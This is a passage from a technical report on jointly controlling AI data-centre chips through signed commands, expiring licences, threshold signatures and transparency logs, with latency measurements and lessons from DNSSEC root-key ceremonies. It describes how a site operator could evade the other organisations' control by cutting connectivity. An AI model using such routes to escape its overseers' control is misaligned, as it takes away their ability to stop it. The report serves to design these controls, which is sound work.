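In a factory or power station, halting may be dangerous. Engineers there usually put availability ahead of the integrity and confidentiality of data, the reverse of the usual order in office computing. Morrison and Whiteside's proposal for industrial commands follows the engineers' order, and its rule is that the system "fails closed on authority, never on safety".

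A receiver that fails closed refuses any command whose authorisation it can't check, including when it can't confirm whether someone has revoked the permission. Refusing a command doesn't stop a process that is already running. For example, an operator who loses contact with a power station can't open a circuit breaker remotely, but the station keeps generating electricity.

The second half of the rule concerns safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Examples are an emergency shutdown and a relay that disconnects an overloaded line. Morrison and Whiteside forbid any design that makes these functions wait for a signature check. They must work even if every network and permission server is unreachable. Otherwise an expired certificate or a faulty clock could prevent a shutdown while a boiler overheated. That could kill people, which is worse than losing the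 day's production that an unnecessary shutdown may lose.

This is a fail-safe rule, meaning that when something goes wrong, the equipment moves to the state that does least harm. Failing closed and failing safe are easy to confuse because both can involve stopping. A receiver that refuses an unverified command to close a valve has failed closed, but the refusal is unsafe if the pressure is rising and the valve should be closed.

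Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge a weakness in the rule. An attacker who can't forge a command may still be able to stop the receiver from checking genuine ones, for example by cutting its connection to the revocation service. The operators then lose control of the plant just when they may need it. The proposed defence is to let the receiver check commands using information it has already stored.

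### Stored keys and out-of-date revocations

A receiver needs a trust anchor, the public key or set of keys that it accepts without further proof. If it keeps a copy, called a cached trust anchor, it can verify signatures without a network connection. Industrial sites need this because operators often deliberately disconnect them from public networks for long periods.

The receiver's copy of the list of valid keys doesn't include changes made since the last update. Suppose the data centre loses its connection on Monday, a thief steals B's key on Tuesday and the other organisations revoke it that afternoon. The receiver still has Monday's list, so it continues to count B's signature.

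Morrison and Whiteside require each site to declare a maximum age for its stored information and to refuse commands once that age is exceeded. The arithmetic is the same as for licences. If a site updates its information every hour and sets a maximum age of 72 hours, it can accept commands for at least 71 hours of an outage. A revocation normally reaches the site within an hour, but during an outage a revoked key can remain usable for up to 72 hours, which gives someone who steals a key a reason to cut the site's connection as well.

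The proposal gives no value for the maximum age. It describes the conflict between prompt revocation and offline operation as unresolved, and managing trust anchors on large numbers of long-lived devices as a largely unsolved problem.

The five organisations could reduce the conflict by setting a different maximum list age for each kind of command. They might require a list less than an hour old for a start or a rule change, since both can usually wait for a repair. They could accept a list of any age for a stop. Someone with a revoked key could then, at worst, stop the system unnecessarily, which matters mainly for a service that people depend on.

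### A training run and a hospital

Suppose the data centre uses some chips to train a new model and others to run a service that helps a hospital decide which patients need urgent treatment. The two approaches handle the same events quite differently.

| Event | Chips with 72-hour licences, renewed daily | Industrial rule |
|---|---|---|
| The cable breaks during a training run | The run halts after 48 to 72 hours | The run continues, but nobody can start another remotely once the stored keys are too old |
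| A blocks all messages to keep the run going | The run halts after 48 to 72 hours | The run continues until it finishes |
| The cable breaks while the hospital is using the service | The service halts after 48 to 72 hours | The service continues under its existing rules |
| The building overheats | The site shuts down at once, and the chips need new licences to restart | The site shuts down at once, and a restart needs a signed command |

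Licences are better for the training run, because an unnecessary halt loses little work if the run saves its progress regularly. Under the industrial rule, A could escape the other organisations' control by disconnecting the building. Morrison and Whiteside designed that rule to keep unauthorised commands out of a plant, not to restrain the plant's owner.

Because of the licence, the broken cable could halt the hospital's service at four in the morning, even though the fault had nothing to do with that service. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a Center for Cybersecurity Policy critique of an earlier version of the US bill, Luke O'Grady argues that a kill switch could endanger lives if a system in health care or critical infrastructure could not switch to a backup. He gives no example of this happening, but the reasoning holds for any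 service that people can't quickly replace.

The conflict is sharper when an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, because its continued operation may itself be a safety function. If so, an expiring licence would let an authorisation check shut off a safety function, which Morrison and Whiteside forbid. The operators would need a backup that didn't depend on licensed chips, or would have to exempt the chips that balance the grid.

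Slowing the chips down is a possible compromise. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. If response time rose in proportion, an answer that normally took two seconds would take more than three minutes, which would be little better for the hospital than a halt. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes finer control by restricting a chip's access to its own memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, this cut performance on typical language-model calculations by up to 80%. At that level, the two-second answer would take about ten seconds. A hospital might manage with that for a few days, but a service already running at full capacity could handle only a fifth of its requests.

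O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could also restrict only one capability. Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, so an expired licence could disable those connections while each chip continued to work alone. A small hospital model that fits on one chip would keep running, but a large model spread over several chips would stop or run too slowly to be useful.

The organisations could also give the hospital's chips much longer licences. With 30-day licences renewed daily, the service would survive any outage of up to 29 days, provided the power stayed on. But those chips could train a model for up to 30 days after the organisations withdrew permission. A, which runs the building, would also have a reason to overstate how many chips the hospital uses. The other organisations would need to inspect the site or restrict the connections between those chips.

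An emergency stop at the site itself shouldn't need a signature under either approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, points out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. A already has this ability, so requiring a signature would only delay a justified stop. With Petrie's off-switches, A could not restart the chips alone, because their allowances would be back at zero and new licences would need three signatures. Even a brief power cut during a network outage would therefore keep the hospital's service off until new licences arrived, so the service would need backup power.

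A stop command that D sends from elsewhere needs a signature, because otherwise anyone who could reach the network could shut down the hospital's service. The receiver can check D's signature against its stored keys without contacting anybody. If the message doesn't get through, D can telephone the site and ask A's staff to cut the power. If they refuse, D can only withhold its signature from the next licence. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two other organisations would also have to withhold theirs to block the licence, and the run could still continue for up to 72 hours.

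## Measurements of the delay that signing, agreement and logging add

When the network works, a jointly signed command can take effect in a fraction of a second. The exact figure depends mostly on how far apart the organisations are, and on whether people or machines approve the command. The time between A's request and the receiver's action has up to five parts:

1. Making the signatures.
2. Waiting for enough organisations to answer.
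3. Checking the signatures.
4. Agreeing on an order, if several machines must carry out the same commands in the same sequence.
5. Recording the command, if the receiver waits for the log to confirm it.

Researchers have measured the computing more often than the waiting, because one machine is enough to measure it.

### Half a millisecond on a laptop

Figuera timed the cryptography in Sello, his protocol for signed receipts, on an Apple M2 laptop. After 500 warm-up receipts, the program made and checked 1,000 receipts in each of ten runs. Encrypting and signing a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds (ms), and verifying and decrypting one took a median of 0.28 ms. About one receipt in a hundred took more than 1.5 ms to create. Each receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request. The laptop was busy with other work, so a dedicated server might be faster.

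These figures cover the time taken to make and check signatures. Figuera did not measure submission to a real log; the log was a mock-up inside the same program, and no message crossed a network. The 0.45 ms therefore includes the time taken to produce evidence but not the time taken to get it to a place where the receiver can't suppress it.

*Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), a proposal for coordination between organisations, also gives timings only from a single machine and leaves network delay to future work.

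### Waiting for the third answer

Suppose A sends a start command to all five signing servers at once, and A, B, C, D and E answer after 20, 60, 90, 150 and 220 ms respectively. A must wait 90 ms for the third answer under a 3-of-5 rule, and 220 ms for the last under a 5-of-5 rule. If each server had to receive the previous signature before adding its own, even the three fastest would take 20 + 60 + 90 = 170 ms.

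Requiring every server to respond also makes each command wait for the slowest one. If each server independently stalls for two seconds on one request in a hundred, a 5-of-5 rule delays about one command in 20. A 3-of-5 rule delays about one in 100,000, because at least three servers have to stall on the same command.

The 90 ms figure holds only if any three signatures will do. The envelope described earlier lists its approvers, so if A lists itself, B and D, A has to wait 150 ms for D even though C has already answered. A could instead send a separate envelope for each of the ten possible groups of three, all with the same nonce so that the receiver acts on only one. Each organisation would sign at most six of them, leaving out any group it didn't accept. This would bring the wait back to about 90 ms and, on hardware like Figuera's, add less than 3 ms of computing.

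FROST, the threshold protocol described earlier, needs two exchanges of messages with a group chosen in advance. These take 180 ms with A, B and C, or 300 ms if the coordinator picks D instead of C. The organisations can complete the first exchange before anyone has drafted a command, which halves the wait, but each must then store its secret random numbers safely until it uses them.

*Thetacrypt* (2025) tested FROST and other threshold schemes on 7, 31 and 127 servers, first in one Frankfurt data centre and then spread over Frankfurt, Sydney, Toronto and San Francisco. Each server had one virtual processor. A message's round trip took about 0.65 ms inside Frankfurt and about 100 ms between the distant sites. Spreading the servers out made each signature slower but hardly changed how many the system could produce per second. With FROST, 7 servers handled about 64 requests a second before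 delays rose sharply, while 127 servers handled only one. Five organisations that send 50 start commands a year would stay far below either limit.

Faster computers can't reduce the delay caused by distance. Light takes about 85 ms to travel the 17,000 km from London to Sydney through optical fibre, so a round trip takes at least 170 ms.

### Signatures that would resist a quantum computer

A quantum computer that could break FROST could also break Ed25519, the signature type used in Sello. NIST has standardised two replacements, ML-DSA (based on lattice mathematics) and SLH-DSA (based on hash functions), which both produce much larger signatures. The table uses the sizes in the standards, and the number after each name identifies a version.

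| Scheme | Public key | One signature | Three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 192 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 7,260 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 9,927 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 23,568 bytes |

Ten kilobytes is nothing to a data centre, though it may be a lot for a small security chip.

ML-DSA is fast on ordinary computers. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports about 0.5 ms for one ML-DSA-65 signature. SLH-DSA can be far slower. *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (2026) timed the opening exchange of a secure web connection, during which the server must produce a signature. The exchange took less than 1 ms on average with ML-DSA throughout, but about 1.4 seconds when the server's own key used SLH-DSA. Some configurations stayed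 fast with SLH-DSA only in the root certificate, which an authority signs long before anyone connects. The five organisations could likewise use SLH-DSA to sign the list of authorised signers and ML-DSA to sign commands.

ML-DSA's signing time is also unpredictable, because the signer sometimes has to discard a result that would leak information about the key and start again. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) timed 10,000 ML-DSA-44 signatures on the RP2040, a cheap microcontroller. The fastest took about 80 ms, one in a hundred took more than 584 ms, and the slowest took 1,157 ms. A designer therefore can't count on such a chip to sign a receipt within 100 ms.

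These retries also make ML-DSA hard to turn into a threshold signature, because the signers must decide together whether to discard a result without revealing their key shares. For a 3-of-5 rule, the Shamir-based design took between 5.8 and 22 ms, depending on the version, compared with 0.5 ms for a single signer. The fastest version relies on secure enclaves. These times are too short to include sending messages across an ocean. Kao (2026), in *TALUS*, reports computing times of a few milliseconds for another design, but did not measure the one or two network round trips that he says would account for most of the delay in practice. The rival schemes in his comparison need from 3 rounds of messages per attempt to 29 rounds in total. If each round took 100 ms, 29 rounds would take almost three seconds.

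*Mithril* (del Pino, Celi and colleagues, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in January, describes one of those rivals, a threshold version of ML-DSA that supports up to six organisations. Its designers tested it over a wide-area network, between an Apple computer in Taipei and small Amazon cloud servers elsewhere. One signing attempt took 620 ms with two signers, in Taipei and Virginia, and 751 ms with four, after they added two in London. The link between Taipei and Virginia evidently accounted for most of the delay. Each attempt succeeds at least half the time, so four signers might need up to 1.5 seconds on average.

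A combined signature makes the final command smaller but can increase the total traffic. Compared with three separate signatures, it saves the receiver 4,840 bytes with ML-DSA-44 but only 128 bytes with Ed25519. Each Mithril signer has to exchange about 73,500 bytes per attempt to produce a combined ML-DSA-44 signature under a 3-of-5 rule.

These schemes are still proposals. *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) describes another, from researchers at JPMorgan, designed for larger groups, and notes that NIST has called for threshold schemes. Both Mithril and Quorus produce signatures that ordinary ML-DSA software can check, so a receiver that already accepts ML-DSA wouldn't need new software to accept them. SLH-DSA signing is harder to split among several signers, because hashes can't simply be added together the way FROST adds signature shares. For A to E, separate ML-DSA signatures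 are simpler, and they need one exchange of messages and a wait of about 90 ms.

### Agreeing on an order across continents

Agreeing on the order of commands adds no delay when there is a single receiver, because it handles commands in the order it accepts them. If several machines must apply the same commands in the same order, and some may be dishonest, they have to vote. The table gives recent measurements of the delay that voting adds in worldwide networks.

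| Method | Machines | Votes needed | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 16 | 10 | 232 ms |
| Fewer rounds, more votes | 16 | 13 | 176 ms |
| Extra weight for well-connected machines | 16 | 7 or more | 159 ms |
| Mysticeti | 10 | 7 | 316 ms |
| Pangolin | 10 | 6 | 249 ms |

The rows with 16 machines come from Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*. They ran real voting software on a simulated network, using delays measured over a year between 16 Amazon regions on several continents. The other two rows come from *Pangolin* (2026), whose test used Intel Xeon servers with artificial one-way delays of 6 to 140 ms to imitate 13 Amazon regions. The two sets aren't directly comparable because the software and workloads differed.

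In the second row, cutting three steps to two saved 24% of the time instead of a third, because the method needs 13 votes instead of 10 and the leading machine has to wait for more distant voters. Users in some regions waited longer than before. *Message Size Matters* (2025) similarly found that one round that waited for every server took about as long as two rounds that each waited for two-thirds of them. The tests used 25 and 85 small Amazon servers in Virginia, São Paulo, Stockholm, Singapore and Sydney.

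Faster methods have drawbacks. Gnan and colleagues also tested letting only seven well-connected machines out of 16 vote, with any five able to decide. European users waited 187 ms for a reply, compared with 365 ms under ordinary voting. Both set-ups tolerated two dishonest machines, but ordinary voting among 16 can be set to tolerate five. A committee would also be politically awkward for A to E, because an organisation could lose its vote for having a server far from the others. Pangolin needs fewer votes because each machine has a secure enclave that stops it from sending conflicting messages to different peers, but this protection is lost if someone breaks the enclaves.

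### Seconds to reach a public log

Writing to a public log can take longer than all the other automated steps. According to Sigstore, version 2 of its Rekor log takes "a few seconds" to respond because it collects entries into batches. Sigstore accepts the delay because batching lets the log handle more entries and supports witnesses.

Tessera, open-source software for running such logs, first returns a permanent entry number and then adds the entry to the log's tree within seconds, according to transparency.dev's *Introducing Trillian Tessera*. A receiver that acts on the number alone saves time but has only the operator's promise, without an inclusion proof. If A to E act as the witnesses and three of them must sign the new state, collecting their signatures adds roughly another 90 ms.

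A log that handles many entries can still be slow to confirm each one. transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports more than 10,000 entries a second, but that figure measures the log's capacity, not how long a single entry waits. The five organisations send only 50 commands a year, so they could run their own log with a batch size of one. Tessera's documentation calls this setting expensive, but the expense would be negligible at that volume. A batch size of one would also keep entries in the order of submission if the sender waits for each entry's number before submitting the next. Tessera doesn't guarantee the order within a larger batch.

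### A delay budget, with machines and with people

A delay budget takes the latest acceptable time for an action and divides the time available before it among the parts of the process. Here are two ways to handle the same start command under a 3-of-5 rule. The second uses Pangolin's figure for agreement and assumes that "a few seconds" means three.

| Part | One receiver, logging afterwards | Ten machines vote, public log confirms first |
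|---|---|---|
| Making signatures | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Waiting for the third answer | 90 ms | 90 ms |
| Checking signatures | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Agreeing on an order | None | 249 ms |
| Recording | None | 3,000 ms |
| Total | 92 ms | 3.3 seconds |

If a command must take effect within one second, the first arrangement meets that limit with more than 900 ms to spare, but the second misses it. Faster signatures would not change either result.

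Suppose people approve the command instead of servers. Staff at A, B, C and D take 4, 9, 15 and 40 minutes, and E's only authorised officer is asleep for seven hours. Approval takes 15 minutes under the 3-of-5 rule and at least seven hours under the 5-of-5 rule. Even the slower machine arrangement adds only about 0.4% to the 15 minutes, so the organisations can reasonably require the log to confirm every human-approved command before the receiver acts.

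The way people are organised affects the delay much more. If B's officer can't begin until A's has finished, and C's waits for B's, the delay grows from 15 minutes to 28. A second authorised officer at C who could answer in ten minutes would save more time than all the cryptographic improvements in this section combined, but would also give a thief another person to deceive.

### Substations, where 20 ms is too late

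Electrical substations have some of the tightest time limits. When a protective relay detects a short circuit, it sends a circuit breaker a message to open before the current damages equipment. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, calls these GOOSE messages. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a delivery limit of 3 ms for the most urgent class. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) gives 4 ms for one common type of protection, and *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) gives 1 to 2 ms for urgent events. The fastest signer in the example takes 20 ms to answer, which exceeds all of these limits.

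The basic messages carry no proof of origin, so any device on the local network can forge one. The 2007 edition of a companion security standard, IEC 62351, recommended RSA digital signatures. Checking a signature took several milliseconds, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The 2020 edition therefore switched to message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to recompute the tag and checks that the two match.

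Herath and colleagues tested AES-GMAC, a message authentication code (MAC) that the standard recommends, on a simulated relay in a test network at Virginia Tech. The computer had a modest processor and 4 GB of memory.

| Check | Average time | Longest time | Forged message | Replayed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC only | 0.38 ms | 0.64 ms | Rejected | Accepted |
| Message order and timing only | 0.25 ms | 0.40 ms | Accepted | Rejected |
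| Both | 0.54 ms | 0.88 ms | Rejected | Rejected |

All three met the 3 ms limit, even when Herath and colleagues included the sender's processing time. The MAC alone accepted a replayed command to open a breaker because the tag was still valid. None of the checks helped when the attacker dropped messages.

Substations also send streams of current and voltage measurements, some of them thousands of times a second. Hussain and colleagues protected these with a lighter MAC, Chaskey-12, on two Raspberry Pi computers. They met the timing requirement in seven of the eight standard message formats. In the eighth, a new message is due every 0.010 ms, but preparing one took 0.072 ms, of which the MAC accounted for only about 0.0005 ms. They used post-quantum cryptography only to set up the shared keys beforehand.

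In these tests, MACs met the deadlines and RSA signatures did not. Neither study tested Ed25519 on a relay. Figuera's timings would fit within 3 ms, but they were measured on a laptop, which has a much faster processor than many relays. ML-DSA signatures are also too large for a normal GOOSE message. The smallest takes 2,420 bytes, and each message travels in a single Ethernet frame, which normally holds at most 1,500.

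A MAC is a poor substitute for a signature in the data centre, because everyone who can check it can also make it. One key for all five organisations would have the same weakness as the shared signing key described earlier. If each organisation shared a separate key with the receiver, the receiver would know who sent a command but couldn't prove it to anyone else, because the receiver could have made the tag itself. This is acceptable in substations because one company usually runs all the devices and mainly wants to keep intruders out. For A to E, replacing signatures with MACs would save at most 2 ms out of 92 and lose the proof of who ordered what.

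### Shortening the wait

The organisations can save far more time by **approving in advance within limits**. Suppose A, B and C sign a permission that lets A start jobs of up to 200 chips until midnight. The receiver then needs only A's signature for each job, so the wait falls from 90 ms to 20 ms, or from 15 minutes to 4 when people are involved. B and C give up the chance to judge each job, and a thief who steals A's key can use whatever remains of the permission. The permission also needs a limit on the total number of chips. Otherwise, A could start ten 200-chip jobs at once without the approval that a single 2,000-chip job requires. To enforce this limit, the receiver has to keep a running count that survives a restart, like its record of used approvals.

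**Logging after execution** removes the few seconds' wait for the log, but C and E lose their advance notice. The record may also never appear if the receiver breaks down before submitting the entry, or if whoever controls the receiver deletes it. To limit the damage from accidental faults, the receiver could save each entry to its own disk first and refuse new start commands while, say, ten entries await confirmation. These measures wouldn't stop someone who has taken over the receiver.

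**Batching** lets each organisation approve many commands with one signature. The organisations arrange the commands in a Merkle tree, like the one in a transparency log, and sign only its root. Pangolin already does this for replies to its users. For 1,000 commands, three separate ML-DSA-65 signatures per command take up 9.9 megabytes. In a batch, three signatures cover all the commands and each command needs only ten hashes, for a total of about 0.33 megabytes. But if a batch closes once a second, a command waits half a second on average before anyone sees it, which is longer than the 90 ms it would have waited for signatures. Batching therefore helps busy systems but adds delay when there are few commands. It also weakens human review, because an officer who objects to one command has to reject the whole batch or ask for a new one, and few people will read 1,000 commands carefully.

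The organisations can also **check only consequential commands**, as in the industrial proposal that reserves a person's signature for the highest of three risk classes. Lower-risk commands then get weaker checks, so an attacker will look for a harmful command that counts as minor. Small changes can also add up to a large one. If the receiver allows any 1% increase in a power limit without joint approval, a hundred such increases nearly triple the limit. The rule should therefore depend on the resulting setting, not on the size of each change.

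A stop command can avoid most of the delay if it needs only one signature and the receiver logs it afterwards. Only the restart then needs three signatures and a vote. Two data centres can each halt as soon as the stop arrives, without agreeing on the order of commands, because a stop overrides every earlier start. D's stop then takes only the one-way trip from D, perhaps 75 ms, plus the time to check one signature.

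## Experience of organisations that already share control of signing keys

Before organisations A to E can approve anything, each has to create a signing key and store it safely. Later they have to replace old keys, revoke stolen ones, recover from the loss of a key and deal with members who leave. Three systems already share this work among several parties, though none controls an AI system.

The oldest such arrangement protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Lookups start from a file called the root zone. To detect forged answers, a computer follows a chain of signatures up to one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the private key in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. According to ICANN's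 *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), each of two sites has seven crypto officers, and a device signs only if three of them take part. Another seven people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and five of them are needed to restore a backup.

Sigstore, the software-signing project that runs the Rekor log, has a root file that lists the keys its users' software should accept. Five keyholders each have a hardware key, and by default three of them must sign a new version of the file. *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (Lorenc, 2021) names the first five keyholders: two from Red Hat and one each from Google, New York University and Purdue University. The two at Red Hat therefore needed only one signature from another organisation to reach three.

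The third system, drand, publishes random numbers that nobody can predict or choose, for uses such as lotteries and blockchains. It is run by the League of Entropy, a group whose founders in 2019 included Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. Each member's server holds a share of one key. For every new number, the servers make a threshold signature, and the hash of that signature is the random number. Unlike FROST, drand's method needs only one message from each server.

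| System | Who holds what | How many must act | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | ICANN has the devices and the access cards, 14 officers have keys to the boxes containing the cards, and 7 other people hold backup shares | 3 of the 7 officers at a site to sign, 5 of 7 share holders to restore a backup | Usually four times a year |
| Sigstore | Five people have a hardware key each | 3 of 5 | At each announced signing event |
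| drand | Each member's server has a share of one key | More than half of the servers | Every 3 or 30 seconds |

### Creating and storing the keys

ICANN creates a root key at a planned ceremony and makes two backups for each site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), written by the part of ICANN that operates the key, forbids using the key until every backup is in its safe. If staff lose track of any backup on the way, they must treat the key as stolen and never use it.

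The five organisations would each create a key in their own building, so they would have nothing to transport. But each would have to trust what the others said about their keys. B could say that its key is in a hardware security module when it is on a laptop. To check, the others could ask for a statement signed by the device and authenticated by the manufacturer's certificate.

E could also cheat by registering a copy of C's public key as its own. Anyone could then present C's signature a second time under E's name, so two real approvals could satisfy a 3-of-5 rule. IANA requires proof of possession, meaning that whoever publishes a public key must show they can sign with the matching private key. In the data centre, each organisation should sign a statement containing its own name and its new public key, and the receiver should refuse a key that is already on its list.

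An organisation that stores a key in one company's device depends on that company. In April 2023 ICANN learned that the maker of its devices would stop producing them and leave the business, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023). The devices could not transfer a private key to another manufacturer's product. This protects against theft, but it meant that ICANN could change suppliers only by creating a new root key, which every computer that checks DNS signatures would then need. Two weeks after publishing the news, ICANN generated a key on the old devices to keep its options open. It never used that key, and generated another on a different company's devices a year later.

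A to E can reduce this risk by buying from different manufacturers, so that one company's withdrawal affects only one or two keys. Members who distrust each other may want this anyway, since B's government might refuse a device made in A's country.

### Who controls the room

IANA requires every officer's card to have the PIN 11223344, which it publishes. This does little harm because the cards never leave ICANN's building. Each card sits in a deposit box inside a safe, and the officer takes home only the key to the box. During a ceremony, three officers fetch their cards and insert them one at a time, and they must stay while the device is active.

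The arrangement broke down twice in early 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found a fault in a security mechanism on the safes on 11 February, the day before a scheduled ceremony in California. Four days later, Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that staff had opened the failed safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place on 16 February. The DNS kept working because signatures from the previous ceremony had not yet expired.

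Then the pandemic stopped the representatives from travelling, so ICANN's staff stood in for four of them at the April ceremony, after the four had sent in their deposit-box keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). When ICANN first raised the idea of using the cards without their holders, Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that it would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The objection has some force because, as Davies (2020) explained in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, the representatives attend so that the wider community can trust that nobody has compromised the key.

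If the officers can't come and ICANN can't get their keys in time, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. Everything needed to activate the devices is in ICANN's own buildings. The 3-of-7 rule therefore stops a lone insider and makes secret use of the key difficult, but it can't stop ICANN as an organisation from signing.

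That is a sensible choice for a key whose failure could disrupt the internet and whose operator most users trust. It would not suit the data centre. If A owned the safe holding all five cards, it could drill open the boxes and start any training run it liked, and the other organisations would have at most a video recording of the break-in. They need the Sigstore arrangement, in which each holder keeps its own key. They also have to accept that, under this arrangement, nobody can restore the group's ability to sign if three members are out of reach.

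### Routine signatures and real decisions

In a root ceremony, the root key signs only the list of root zone keys, including the working keys that Verisign, which maintains the root zone, uses for the next three months. The people present check that the hash of the request matches and that everyone follows the script. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer describes the April 2025 ceremony as the first in two years without an exception to the script.

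Sigstore's keyholders have slightly more to judge, because they are expected to review the changes at each signing event before they sign, which they can do from home. Signing in drand requires no judgement. The faster version produces 28,800 values a day, and each depends only on the key and a round number, so there is no reason for a server to refuse to sign.

The data centre's 50 start commands a year fall between these rates, but each one requires deciding whether the run is acceptable, and a stop command may need that decision within minutes. ICANN's policy requires only that the operator be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. The three systems are therefore good evidence that separate parties can look after keys for years, but poor evidence that they can make many different judgements quickly.

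The two levels of keys would work for AI commands too. Organisation B could keep its main key in a safe and use it four times a year to certify a working key, which its server would use for everyday commands. Someone who stole the working key could use it for three months at most. The receiver would need to know only the main key, so B could replace the working key every month without asking anyone to update a list.

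Signing in advance would work less well for chip licences. In April 2020 ICANN produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the next ceremony in February 2021. ICANN's rules allow it to hold back such signatures and release them when they fall due. A nine-month stock of chip licences would work like the spare licences described earlier, and could delay a withdrawal by nine months.

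### Replacing a key that millions of machines rely on

ICANN has replaced the root key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026. The planned life of a key is five years, but APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes that practical experience has stretched it, and each of the first two keys signed the root for about eight. The latest replacement has four steps:

1. In April 2024, ICANN generated the new key.
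2. In January 2025, it began to publish the new key in the root zone alongside the old one. The machines that look up names, called resolvers, can learn it automatically, but must first wait at least 30 days, to be sure of seeing the new key in more than one validly signed list.
3. On 11 October 2026, the new key took over the signing.
4. On 11 January 2027, ICANN plans to revoke the old key. It plans to begin deleting its copies in April.

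A mistake at the third step can cut people off, because a resolver that has only the old key rejects every signed answer. ICANN postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because of "confusing signals" from the root servers, according to its report *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). ICANN then went ahead knowing that some operators would not be ready, and saw little disruption.

The 2026 replacement also went largely to plan. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change was complete, that some systems had reportedly been affected and that ICANN was looking into them. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated problems. One administrator reported that mail had stopped on servers running an older version of the Ubuntu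 operating system. A router owner found that its built-in software had only the old key.

ICANN needed two and a half years to replace its key because it can't contact every resolver or even count them. Organisations A to E know where their receivers are and could replace a key in an afternoon. If they controlled chips that a manufacturer had sold around the world, their position would be much closer to ICANN's.

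Members who distrust each other must also decide who has to approve a new key for B. If B's old key is enough, anyone who steals it can register a new one and lock B out. If three other members must approve, they can refuse and leave B without a vote. One compromise would be to require signatures from B's old key and one other member, followed by a waiting period in which B's directors could object in person.

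B should be able to revoke its own key alone, because a thief who revoked the key would only lose the use of it. If the other organisations can also revoke B's key, in case B doesn't notice a theft, they can stop B from signing commands by falsely claiming that the key was stolen. They could instead be allowed to suspend the key for a few days, which would give B time to register another.

Nobody can be sure that a revocation has reached every machine. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) says that when the DNS root key was replaced in 2018, resolvers at first reported less reliance on the old key, but the number of queries gradually rose again after the revocation. ICANN therefore does not use such reports to decide when to remove an old key. It sets fixed dates, which it can postpone.

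### Keys that are lost or destroyed

ICANN plans separately for a stolen key, a lost key and a ceremony that it can't hold. If the devices fail but a backup survives, five of the seven share holders can help restore the key. If the backup is gone too, staff generate and publish a new key. Resolvers can't use the old key to verify the new one, so their operators may have to install it by hand.

Shares can disappear without anyone noticing, because their holders may not need them for years. IANA therefore makes every share holder prove once a year that they still have theirs. The backup becomes useless when three of the seven shares are lost. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in any year, the chance of this happening over five years without checks is roughly 20%. Finding and replacing lost shares every year reduces it to about 2%.

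Under a 3-of-5 rule, organisations A to E can survive the loss of two keys, because the remaining three can sign a new list of members. Losing a third key would block every command, including the one that replaces the keys. This would be worse for chips with an embedded off-switch, which stop unless someone signs new licences. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and strictly controlling who can enter those places.

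Every backup can also be stolen. If B keeps a full copy in each of three buildings, and each building has a 2% chance of a theft each year, the chance that a thief gets a copy is almost 6% a year. If B instead splits the backup into three parts, one per building, so that any two restore it, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But B would then lose the backup if two buildings burned down, whereas with full copies it would lose the backup only if all three did.

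B could store the parts with the other four organisations, which already have secure buildings. But if those organisations could restore B's key without B, they could sign as B, and the signatures would no longer prove who approved a command. Where members distrust one another, each has to store its own backup and pay for it.

### When a member leaves

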